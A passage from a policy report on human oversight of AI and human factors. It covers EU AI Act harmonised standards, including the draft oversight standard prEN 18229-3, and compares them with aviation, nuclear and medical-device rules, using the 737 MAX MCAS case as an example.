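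CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they set up in 2021. Its experts write a draft, and the Commission reviews it before the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and other interested parties can comment. The committee then revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standard Drafters* (2026) allows 25 weeks for the enquiry stage (including 12 for the ballot) and 18 weeks for the formal vote, not counting revision time. The Commission must then verify that the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins only at that point.

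Because most drafts were far behind schedule, CEN and CENELEC introduced a shortcut, which their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the enquiry vote on a draft is positive, the standard skips the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. This saves about four months. But if a human factors specialist points out a missing requirement during the enquiry, the correction may come only in the second version, after companies have built their procedures around the first.

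The quality management standard, EN 18286, did not qualify for the shortcut. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's blog post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed the enquiry vote and drew 1,288 comments. The failed vote forced a revision that the shortcut would have postponed. The formal vote on the revised text closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission had cited it.

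### Who takes part and who can object

CEN and CENELEC have members from 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. A draft needs the support of enough national members, representing enough of the population. According to Smith, seventeen organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 can comment on drafts. The consumer body ANEC helped write the draft on quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has commented on several drafts. Trade unions have an interest in human oversight because their members will do much of it.

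After the vote, the Commission can still decline to cite a standard that falls short of the law. Under Article 11 of the EU's standardisation regulation, a member state or the European Parliament can also lodge a formal objection to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. A nurse or recruiter cannot lodge one and has to work through a union or a national standards body. These rules may change, because the Commission has proposed a replacement regulation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

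Outsiders have found the process hard to follow. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of the work on AI standards. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced the Ombudsman's response on 27 November. The texts also cost money, with DIN, the German standards body, charging at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The European Commission accepts that people may request access to the AI standards once CEN and CENELEC have adopted them, which is too late for anyone who wants to influence a draft.

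### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft standard on human oversight is called prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a European standard that is still provisional. In February 2026, a single document covered human oversight, logging and transparency. JTC 21 then split up these subjects, and by August human oversight had its own draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the draft's table of contents. The headings show which subjects the draft covers but not what it requires of a provider. Several of them match problems from the earlier cases.

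| Subject in the headings | Problem it bears on |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Some failures develop faster than anyone can respond |
| Overload and conflict | The hospital's doctor faced 13.5 hours of work in a 12-hour shift |
| Review of oversight assignments | Workload can grow while the software stays the same |
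| Conditions and risk limits for measures left to the deployer | The provider may never have seen the deployer's workplace |
| Awareness of automation bias, and testing for it | A warning notice may not change what people do |
| Training material | Nurses need to know when scores are unreliable |
| Disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition | People need controls that work |

The headings on reaction time and overload are the most important additions, because the list of abilities in Article 14 mentions neither time nor workload. Both appear under "Risk-management integration", which suggests that the provider must consider them for particular risks. In the hiring case, the overload clause might require the supplier to state a minimum review time. The retailer could then work out how many recruiters it needed before buying the system. If the clause only requires providers to take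 overload into account, a sentence in the manual might be enough.

The European draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring depends on people staying vigilant, and alert-triggered intervention depends on the system flagging its own problems. Retrospective review gives people more time, but the Spanish supervisor AESIA discourages it for high-risk uses. The draft gives it its own section, so the drafters apparently consider it acceptable in at least some cases.

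The draft also has a separate heading for providers that can't make real-time intervention work. This could be sensible for failures that develop within seconds, and the draft also has a section on moving the system to a safe state. But it could become a loophole, depending largely on whether a provider must prove that intervention is infeasible and supply a substitute, or may simply declare it infeasible.

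"Residual risk" is the risk that remains after protective measures. Providers have a financial incentive to leave it to deployers, because telling the retailer to have a second recruiter check everything costs a provider much less than improving its software. A limit on how much residual risk providers may leave to deployers would address this. However, *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the scope statement on BSI's website. The retailer could therefore ignore a good staffing recommendation without departing from the standard, although it might breach its duty under Article 26 to follow the provider's instructions.

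The heading "Testing for automation bias" goes beyond the awareness that the Act mentions, and fits Laux and Ruschemeier's stricter reading of the Act. But the whole section on automation bias and human factors takes up less than a page, since both it and the next section begin on page 21. That is hardly enough space to specify who should take part in a test, what tasks they should do, how many errors the system should make and what result counts as a pass. The drafters may have left these choices to the provider.

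Doing so is defensible. The Commission's request bases the standards on accepted good practice and does not oblige the drafters to use experimental research, and nobody has established a general pass mark for resistance to automation bias. But the request also asks for verifiable criteria. As a compromise, the standards could require the provider to set a pass mark in advance, justify it and publish the test result in the instructions. The retailer could then see how many wrongful rejections recruiters catch at a given speed before deciding how many recruiters to employ.

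The draft covers remote biometric identification at greater length, in five sections over about three pages. One section covers the independence of the human reviewers and another their competence. The extra detail is probably there because Article 14 is also more detailed on this subject.

No heading mentions task analysis, function allocation, staffing levels or trials with representative users. The clauses may cover some of this, since it's hard to set a reaction time without analysing the task. But a provider that addressed only the topics in the headings could add oversight to a finished system, whereas human systems integration would involve deciding earlier whether a person should have that job at all.

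DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC had not announced the result of the vote by early December. If the vote was positive, the shortcut should allow publication without a formal vote, and the comments would be held for the next version. If the draft failed and then took as long as the quality management standard, the citation would come around July 2027. That would leave providers of stand-alone systems about five months before their duties begin on 2 December 2027. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so it would probably have to extend the request, as it did in 2025.

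### Human factors in the drafts on risk and quality

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, may address human factors more than its title suggests. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry text from May, adopts the Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and adds that such misuse includes the behaviour of all relevant types of user and may be unintentional. A recruiter who confirms rejections without opening the files arguably fits that description. If so, the supplier would have to analyse the behaviour as a risk and could not dismiss it as the retailer's fault.

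The draft also has a section on testing in real-world conditions, and a note explains that a system's performance is evaluated in its context of use. But the provider decides what risk is acceptable. The draft requires objective criteria for this without specifying levels, so one provider could accept the loss of 10% of suitable applicants and another 40%, as long as each had followed the process and could justify its figure. The drafters will also need to correct a reference to the old combined document on logging, transparency and human oversight, which the committee has since split up.

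The quality management standard deals with the provider's own organisation. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), requires the provider to work out what competence its staff need, make sure they have it, and evaluate any training or other steps it takes. The provider must also consider time when deciding what resources the work requires. These rules apply to people under the provider's control, such as the engineers who design the recruiters' screen, but not to the recruiters. These requirements would let a provider hire human factors specialists, but they don't name that expertise. The draft failed its first vote, so the final wording may differ.

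### What the international standards require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards for use worldwide. Under the European Commission's request, European drafters may build only on those that are compatible with the AI Act. An international standard can therefore be useful to a company without giving it any presumption of conformity.

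| Standard | Edition or status | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42105, human oversight of AI | Draft, with a ballot that closed in February 2026 | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | First edition, 2023 | Requirements for an organisation's management processes |
| ISO 9241-210, human-centred design | Second edition, 2019 | Requirements and recommendations for the design process |
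| ISO/TR 9241-810, robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems | Technical report, 2020 | Discussion of ergonomic issues, with no requirements |
| IEC 61508, functional safety | Second edition, 2010, with a third in preparation | Requirements for safety functions, with reliability targets |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, functional safety and AI | Technical specification in several parts | Requirements and guidance for using AI in safety functions |

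ISO/IEC 42105 is the closest match to Article 14 by subject. But DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists the draft under the title "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems", and an auditor cannot certify compliance with guidance. A hospital could use the document as a checklist, but before putting it into a contract, it would have to turn the recommendations it wanted to enforce into obligations, for example by replacing advice on adequate time with a number of minutes.

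ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that auditors can certify an organisation against. It requires an organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, ensure competence and manage AI risks. It applies to organisations that use or supply AI, which makes it more relevant to a hospital than EN 18286. In early 2026, CEN and CENELEC were considering adopting it as a European standard, but ETUC notes that they did not intend to harmonise it under the AI Act. Certification would cover the hospital's management processes, so the hospital could pass an audit even if the night doctor had more sepsis calls than one person could answer.

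ISO 9241-210 is the closest of the six to ordinary human factors engineering. Designers who follow it study the users, their tasks and their surroundings, derive requirements from what they learn, produce a design, and evaluate it from the users' point of view. They repeat these activities until the design meets the requirements. The hospital's specialist worked in much the same way. The standard sets no pass mark and doesn't cover staffing, so it would help the hospital improve the alert but not decide how many nurses should answer it.

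ISO/TR 9241-810 applies ergonomics to systems that act with some independence, a subject that ISO 9241-210 covers only in general terms. It is a technical report, so it informs designers but sets no requirements, and it predates the spread of AI agents.

Functional safety covers protective functions that must work when something goes wrong, such as shutting down a plant when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508 grades these functions by how reliable they have to be. At the second of its four levels, a function that operates only occasionally must have less than a 1 in 100 chance of failing when it is needed.

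Human performance can undo that reliability. Suppose an AI alarm fails in 1% of emergencies and the operator who should respond misses 10% of the alarms. The probability that the protection as a whole works is

0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891

So the system fails in about 11 emergencies out of 100, although the alarm itself almost meets the target. A perfect alarm would lower that figure only to 10. A large improvement requires redesigning the operator's task or removing the operator from the chain.

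### The claim that human factors standards are missing

Vatn and Myklebust, researchers at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describe a "significant and unresolved standardization gap" in human factors. Their article, *Human factors in the age of AI* (2026), appeared in May in a newsletter on safety-critical systems. They say the next edition of IEC 61508 will refer more clearly to documents on AI, including ISO/IEC TS 22440, and to cybersecurity standards, but that its treatment of human factors remains limited and largely implicit. They want human factors to have comparable weight, with explicit references to other standards and with requirements for every stage of a system's life.

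The claim rests on an argument that AI changes design work. Vatn and Myklebust point out that developers of rule-based software could test it with users in repeated rounds until it was ready. A system that developers keep retraining has no such clear endpoint, so AI specialists, users and experts in the field have to keep working together for as long as the system is in use. This would particularly affect ISO 9241-210, which allows for repeated rounds of design and testing. A company that treats the final evaluation as the end of the work may still miss a later update that changes how the system fails.

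Vatn and Myklebust's short article does not survey the field. Its main example is IEC 61508, and it doesn't discuss ISO 9241-210, ISO/TR 9241-810 or the draft ISO/IEC 42105. Some industries also have detailed human factors standards, such as IEC 62366 for medical devices. Vatn and Myklebust do mention ANSI/HFES 400, a US standard for rating how ready a system is for its users, as something companies can apply now. Their claim holds up best in a narrower form, that no general standard sets binding requirements for human factors work on modern AI systems.

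The European draft on human oversight appeared three months after the article and fills part of that gap. If its clauses cover what their headings indicate, providers of high-risk systems will have to address reaction time, overload and automation bias, and do some testing. Developers of industrial safety systems who work to IEC 61508 would gain less, because the draft supports the AI Act and covers only oversight, not the whole design process. It also offers little to organisations that use AI, beyond what providers pass on to them.

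ISO/IEC 25880, a proposed standard, might eventually help organisations that buy AI systems. According to ETUC, it would set requirements and guidance for putting "human-machine teaming" into practice within an organisation. That could extend to staffing, shifts and the division of work, which the provider doesn't control. But national bodies had until April 2026 to vote on whether to start the project, so a hospital buying a system now will have to write its own terms on these matters.

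## Human factors rules for aircraft and nuclear plants

Companies that make large aircraft or build nuclear plants must convince a government authority that people will be able to work safely with the finished product, and the authority can refuse approval. Aviation authorities require proof that a trained crew can do its job with the equipment. The US nuclear regulator also reviews the whole design process, from the first analysis of tasks to tests with operators in a simulator.

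### The aviation rule on crew error

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the EU. Section 25.1302 of the US code for large aircraft covers the equipment pilots use from their seats. The European code has a section with the same number and title, as EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* page shows. The FAA adopted its version to reduce crew errors that stem from design and to help crews detect and manage the errors they still make, according to the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013).

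The current text of *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, on eCFR, requires a company applying for approval to show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks its function involves. The company must show this for each system alone and in combination with the others.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to add AI software that recommends where to land if an engine fails. Section 25.1302 would require the following:

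- Pilots have the controls and information they need for the task, such as runway lengths and remaining fuel.
- The information is clear, precise enough for the task, and quick enough to reach in an emergency.
- Pilots can tell what their own actions have done, where safety depends on it. They would need to know, for example, whether accepting a recommendation also changes the autopilot's route.
- The software behaves predictably and lets pilots intervene in a way that suits the task.
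- As far as practicable, the equipment helps pilots manage the errors that the manufacturer can reasonably expect, such as accepting an airport whose runway is closed.

The duty to help with errors doesn't cover slips in flying the aircraft by hand, recklessness, malice, or acts under threat of violence.

The aircraft rule is stricter than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires a provider to "enable" oversight as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The aircraft manufacturer has to show that crews can do the work, although the rule sets no pass mark. Predictability could be the hardest requirement to meet for a system that has learned from data.

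Applicants can show compliance with the aviation code through analysis, tests or both. They can run evaluations with pilots in a mock-up, a simulator or a real aircraft. In a typical simulator session, the applicant introduces a failure and observes whether the pilots notice it and how they respond. The reliability of the result depends on how accurately the session reproduces the failure, as Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX showed.

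### What Boeing assumed about 737 MAX pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted when either of two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, it acted again five seconds later.

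On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined how Boeing had assessed the risk. The report deals mainly with the code's sections on flight controls, safety assessment and alerts, so the case is not a direct test of section 25.1302.

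Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, and rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to deal with it. The table compares Boeing's expectations with what happened on the two accident flights and on an earlier Lion Air flight on which the same aircraft had the same fault.

| Boeing's assumption | What the crews did |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the problem from the movement of the trim wheel, the flight path or the force on the control column | The crew of the earlier flight noticed the automatic movement only after countering it several times |
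| Pilots immediately adjust the stabiliser to remove the extra force | The Lion Air accident crew countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the last few in full. The Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first |
| Pilots follow a memorised procedure that disconnects the stabiliser's motor | No crew did so at the first movement. The Ethiopian crew apparently did after the second, but the aircraft was still out of balance, and the flight data suggest that they later reconnected the motor |

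The crew of the earlier flight eventually disconnected the motor and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The response that Boeing expected was therefore possible, but each of the three crews that faced this kind of failure responded differently.

Boeing had tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but it had simulated only the movement of the stabiliser. It told the NTSB that it had wanted to test the response to MCAS whatever the cause. In the real failure, the faulty sensor also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, as well as alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

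Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond promptly and correctly also lowered the hazard's severity rating. That rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training, so the lower rating required less protection against a slow or mistaken response. An AI provider that counts on human review when it estimates the remaining risk could make the same mistake.

FAA guidance had allowed this assumption. One passage on flight testing stated that pilots would take "immediate action" to reduce the forces on the controls. A joint FAA and industry study had warned in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. In seven recommendations, the NTSB called on the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure, develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and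 require tools that help crews identify the most urgent action. NTSB officials stressed that the report did not judge the pilots' actions, which was a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers of large aircraft to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The Act also barred the FAA from approving new designs after December 2022 unless their alerting systems help crews decide what to do first. Two further versions of the 737 MAX were awaiting approval at the deadline, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements. Better alerts should reduce confusion, but manufacturers still need to test how crews respond to them.

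### EASA's rules for AI

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how the system and its user divide the work. It describes the levels in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The examples in this table are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without interacting with the user or contributing to a decision | Sorting old sensor records |
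| 1 | Assists a person who gathers information, analyses it or decides | Recommending an airport after an engine failure |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Changing the route while the pilots supervise |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flying a cargo drone that nobody is watching |

Each level raises a different human problem. At Level 1, pilots may anchor on the recommendation. At Level 2, they may lose track of events while they supervise. At Level 3, an applicant can't rely on anyone to intervene, so the safety argument has to rest on the system and the limits people set beforehand.

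EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a clear and workable role, including training, responsibility, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover from its failures. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. If the FAA had pressed Boeing on that question, the simulator tests might have included the other alerts.

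EASA also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk. It would allow some AI tools to go without formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. But an engineer who sees the tool's answer before checking an engine part may not be an independent check. An authority could address this by asking for the error rate of the tool and the engineer working together.

EASA develops its technical guidance in a series of concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 and introduces guidance on teams of people and AI. The proposed third issue, published on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3 and further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August and described the paper as the last planned under its current AI roadmap.

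Binding requirements will come through separate rulemaking. The AI Act reaches aviation largely through the sector's own rules, because its Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation regulation. On 10 November 2025, EASA published proposal NPA 2025-07, which would turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into detailed specifications for aviation. The consultation was to last three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first of two steps. The second, planned for 2026, would build the general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, EASA was still presenting NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

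### How the US nuclear regulator reviews a design

Poor control room design contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants in the United States, later introduced a rule that control rooms must reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles". The rule is section 50.34(f)(2)(iii) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and section 52.47 extends it to companies that seek approval for a standard reactor design. Other sections require minimum numbers of licensed operators and a simulator for training.

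NRC staff judge compliance with the help of NUREG-0711, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, whose third revision dates from 2012. It defines "state of the art" as practices that human factors specialists currently accept and that have support in peer-reviewed standards, research or industrial experience. The model is not binding. Applicants can also depart from the broader plan to which it belongs, NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2018), but they must identify the differences and justify their alternative. The arrangement resembles the AI Act's use of harmonised standards, except that an NRC reviewer examines each design before the plant can operate.

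The review has twelve elements:

| Element | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Programme management | A qualified human factors team has a plan and enough authority to carry it out |
| Operating experience | The designers have studied human factors problems in similar earlier plants |
| Function allocation | The split between people and automation suits the strengths and limits of both |
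| Task analysis | The designers know what each task requires, including information, time and skills |
| Staffing and qualifications | There are enough suitably qualified people for all plant conditions |
| Important human actions | The designers have identified the actions that matter most for safety and made errors in them less likely |
| Human-system interface | Alarms, displays and controls follow from the task analysis |
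| Procedures | Instructions are accurate, complete and easy to use |
| Training | Courses follow from the knowledge and skills that the tasks require |
| Verification and validation | The design meets the guidelines, and crews can operate the plant safely with it |
| Implementation | The plant as built matches the design that passed the tests |
| Monitoring | Human performance doesn't decline once the plant is running |

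The first element addresses a weakness in the Patriot programme, where evaluators could report a training problem but could not make anyone fix it. The NRC expects the human factors team to be able to stop the installation or use of a product until the problem is fixed. The applicant must also write human factors requirements into every subcontract that contributes to the programme.

### From function allocation to staffing

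Suppose a nuclear plant's designers want to include an AI system that diagnoses coolant leaks. They first decide how much to automate. NUREG-0711 lists five options: manual control, shared operation, automation that acts with the operator's consent, automation that acts unless a predefined situation requires a person, and full automation. If a leak requires a response within seconds, they should probably automate the response. But they should leave a function to people if it needs human judgement, or if automating it would make operators bored or cause them to lose the situation awareness they need to take over. They also have to count the work of monitoring the automation and detecting its failures, which Bainbridge thought designers overlooked.

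For the most important human actions, the applicant must show that the time required plus a safety margin fits within the time available. Suppose engineers calculate that operators have 20 minutes to isolate a leak. A crew needs three minutes to confirm the alarm, five to find the leak and six to close the right valve, which makes 14. A four-minute margin brings the total to 18, so the task is feasible. If the night crew has to call in a technician who takes five minutes to arrive, the total rises to 23, and the designers have to add staff, change the equipment or automate the task.

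The applicant must explain why the margin is large enough, and may rely only on alarms and displays that would work during the accident. If a leak could disable the sensors that feed the AI system, the crew must be able to finish in time without the system's advice.

The task analysis then determines the staffing. The applicant must plan for emergencies and maintenance as well as normal operation, and consider whether operators have other duties, such as serving in the fire brigade. A company that wants fewer licensed operators than the regulations require needs an exemption. Staffing is therefore part of the approval, whereas the AI Act lets the deployer decide how many people supervise a system.

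### Testing crews in a simulator

The main test is "integrated system validation", in which crews deal with realistic situations in a simulator or a similar representation of the plant. The NRC's criteria cover most of the ways in which an applicant could make a poor design look good:

- The people who run the test must never have worked on the design.
- The participants must represent the plant's future staff. Designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews picked for their skill are all unsuitable.
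- The tests must include crews of the minimum permitted size.
- The simulator must reproduce the whole interface, including displays that a scenario doesn't require, because they can affect how people use the others.
- Participants receive normal training but don't practise the test scenarios.
- The applicant must choose its measures in advance and identify which of them decide whether the design passes. They include the plant's condition, task times, errors, workload and situation awareness.

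If a crew fails on one of the deciding measures, the applicant must resolve the problem before the design can be accepted, and should normally evaluate the solution with the same method that revealed the problem. The requirement to reproduce the whole interface is especially relevant to the 737 MAX because Boeing's simulation left out the alerts that competed for the pilots' attention.

Applicants write detailed plans for these tests. Reed's *AP1000 Human Factors Engineering Integrated System Validation Plan*, for a Westinghouse reactor, includes repeated trials, minimum and maximum crew sizes, a method of measuring situation awareness, and criteria for repeating a test. A more recent example is the *Human Factors Engineering Verification and Validation Implementation Plan* (2024) from NuScale, which designs small reactors.

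The NRC doesn't set general pass marks. An applicant can derive its criteria from engineering requirements, the performance of existing plants or expert judgement, and must explain its choice. Small samples also limit what the tests can show. If eight crews all pass a scenario, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit). The NRC therefore expects applicants to allow for more variation in real operation than in the test, and to document the test's limits.

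O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger (2012), three of the model's developers, argue in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3* that a design deserves the most confidence if it is backed by a qualified team, sound analyses, proven technology and thorough tests. This is a reasonable view of good practice, but it isn't evidence that plants reviewed this way have fewer accidents. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for a simple comparison to show whether they do.

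Once a plant has fuel in its reactor, the operator must track human performance and correct any decline before it threatens safety. The NRC doesn't expect plants to repeat the full validation periodically, and regular simulator training can provide much of the evidence. But a modification that changes people's tasks or workload may require a new validation.

### The NRC, AI and faster licensing

The NRC has not replaced the 2012 model with a version for AI. Its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711)* page, last reviewed in April 2025, lists that model, the third revision, as the latest. Parts of the model already suit AI because they cover monitoring automated systems and responding when they fail. The model's preference for proven technology is harder to reconcile with systems that learn from data. In 2024 the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts published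 a paper on AI in nuclear applications that included human and organisational factors among its principles.

Political pressure on the NRC has been mainly about speed. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, required the agency to overhaul its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That leaves little time to design a control room, build a simulator and test crews.

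The existing model offers one way to meet such a deadline. If an applicant hasn't finished a human factors activity, the NRC can base its finding on a detailed plan for the work. For a standard reactor design, it requires later inspections and tests to confirm that the applicant has followed the plan. The NRC therefore doesn't have to delay every decision until the last simulator test. But a serious problem found after approval will cost more to fix, and the applicant will have a stronger reason to blame training instead of the design.

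### What makes this possible

These reviews depend on conditions that most AI products lack. The FAA and the NRC can withhold approval, so applicants must produce the evidence even if customers don't ask for it. Aircraft and reactor designs are few, and each is expensive enough to justify years of analysis. The sepsis alert supplier from the earlier example may update its software every month, and a general-purpose chatbot can have millions of users with different aims.

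Pilots and reactor operators also have licences, standard training and written procedures. An applicant can therefore say who the users will be and what they should do, and can test a representative sample of them. A provider of hiring software knows much less about the recruiters who will use it. For a chatbot, even the tasks are open-ended, so nobody can complete a task analysis or build a simulator that covers all its uses.

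The difference is smaller for AI built for a specific task. A hospital knows which nurses will receive its sepsis alerts, can train them, and can simulate a night shift well enough to learn whether they respond in time. The supplier could run such tests at a few representative hospitals before selling the system more widely. The tests would not require a full-scale replica of the hospital, but they would have to include the other alarms and patients that compete for a nurse's attention.

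Boeing had nearly all of these advantages, including licensed pilots, a simulator, an established procedure and a regulator that could refuse approval. The FAA still accepted an assumption about pilots that Boeing had tested only in a simplified form. An AI regulator with the same powers would also need specialists who can recognise an unrealistic test and are allowed to insist on a better one.

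## Human factors rules for medical devices, road vehicles and machinery

Companies that make home heart monitors, cars or factory machines usually can't count on trained crews, as makers of airliners and reactors can. They neither train nor employ most of their users, many of whom will never read the manual. Medical device companies watch a sample of ordinary users try the finished device. The rules for cars limit how long a driver may look away from the road. EU machinery law sets design principles but no measure of how well people perform.

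### How medical device companies look for use errors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its nonbinding guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), explains how companies should find and prevent "use errors", meaning actions or omissions that the manufacturer did not expect and that caused or could cause harm. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2026, after announcing that it planned only minor updates.

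Suppose a company develops a home heart monitor whose AI software tells patients to rest, ring a doctor or call an ambulance. The company starts with a use-related risk analysis, which lists every task, the errors people could make, the harm that could follow and the measure that should prevent it. A task is "critical" if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. Noticing the ambulance warning is critical, while choosing the display language is not.

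Engineers normally define risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity. For use errors, the FDA puts more weight on severity, because the probability is very hard to estimate and many errors are discovered only by watching people use the device. A company that follows this advice can't play down a hazard by assuming, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, that users will respond well.

A company should first remove hazards through design if it can, then add protective measures such as alarms. Instructions and training come last because people forget what they learned and may not have the manual at hand.

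During development, the company runs formative tests to find weaknesses while changes are still cheap. These can be informal. Employees may take part, and researchers may ask participants to think aloud. The final validation test is stricter:

- At least 15 people from each distinct group of users take part. If patients wear the monitor and nurses fit it, the company needs 30. Even so, 15 people can easily miss an error that affects one user in 20.
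- Employees can't take part, except in rare cases where all the device's users work for the manufacturer.
- Participants get the same training as real users, or none if real users get none. After any training the company waits, for an hour or for several days, because people forget.
- Participants attempt every critical task with the final design, in realistic conditions such as dim light or noise. They don't think aloud, because real users don't.
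- Researchers ask open questions about things they can't observe, such as whether patients know that a pacemaker makes the monitor unreliable.
- Afterwards, researchers interview participants about each error. Some will have made several without noticing.

The FDA sets no pass rate. If 14 of the 15 patients respond to the ambulance warning, the company has to find out why the other patient didn't and whether a design change would help, rather than simply report 93% success. It can't promise more training or a clearer manual without data showing that these work. Nor can it put off a feasible fix until the next version. It may leave a serious risk in place only if reducing the risk further is impractical and the device's benefits outweigh it.

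IEC 62366-1, the international standard in this field, describes a similar process called "usability engineering" and calls the final test a "summative evaluation". It lets the manufacturer choose the number of participants. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), a draft that the agency has since replaced, took many of its definitions from the standard.

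The definition of a use error is hard to apply to AI because it depends on what the manufacturer expected users to do. Suppose the monitor wrongly tells a patient to rest, and the patient obeys. If the manufacturer expected patients to follow the advice, the fault lies with the software and the patient has made no use error. But obeying could count as a use error if the manufacturer expected patients to notice when the advice contradicts their symptoms. A company that never claimed users would catch the AI's mistakes could therefore pass the test even if none of them did.

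### What the FDA asks to see, and its guidance on AI

Companies do not have to submit all of this work. A final guidance of May 2026, which the FDA has applied since 1 August, sorts applications by how much human factors evidence they need. The agency explained it at a public event, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), with these examples:

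| Product | What the company submits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects lesions in the gut, with an improved algorithm | A conclusion and a short summary | Nothing changes in the interface, the users or the labelling |
| Implanted infusion pump with a larger reservoir | Reasons for not submitting a test | The labelling changes, but no critical task does |
| New single-use blood lancet | Reasons for not submitting a test | It has critical tasks, but its design is simple and familiar |
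| The same pump, with a touchscreen and new icons for programming it | A full report with a new validation test | The change affects critical tasks on a complex interface with known use errors |

The 2022 draft would have required a validation test for the lancet because it has critical tasks. The final version lets companies argue that a test is unnecessary, based on the interface's history, its complexity and existing safeguards. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, Lenz (2026) expects the FDA and companies to disagree about some cases, and advises companies to have test results ready because reviewers are likely to ask for them. The categories determine what a company submits, but it must still do human factors work during development, and inspectors may ask for the records.

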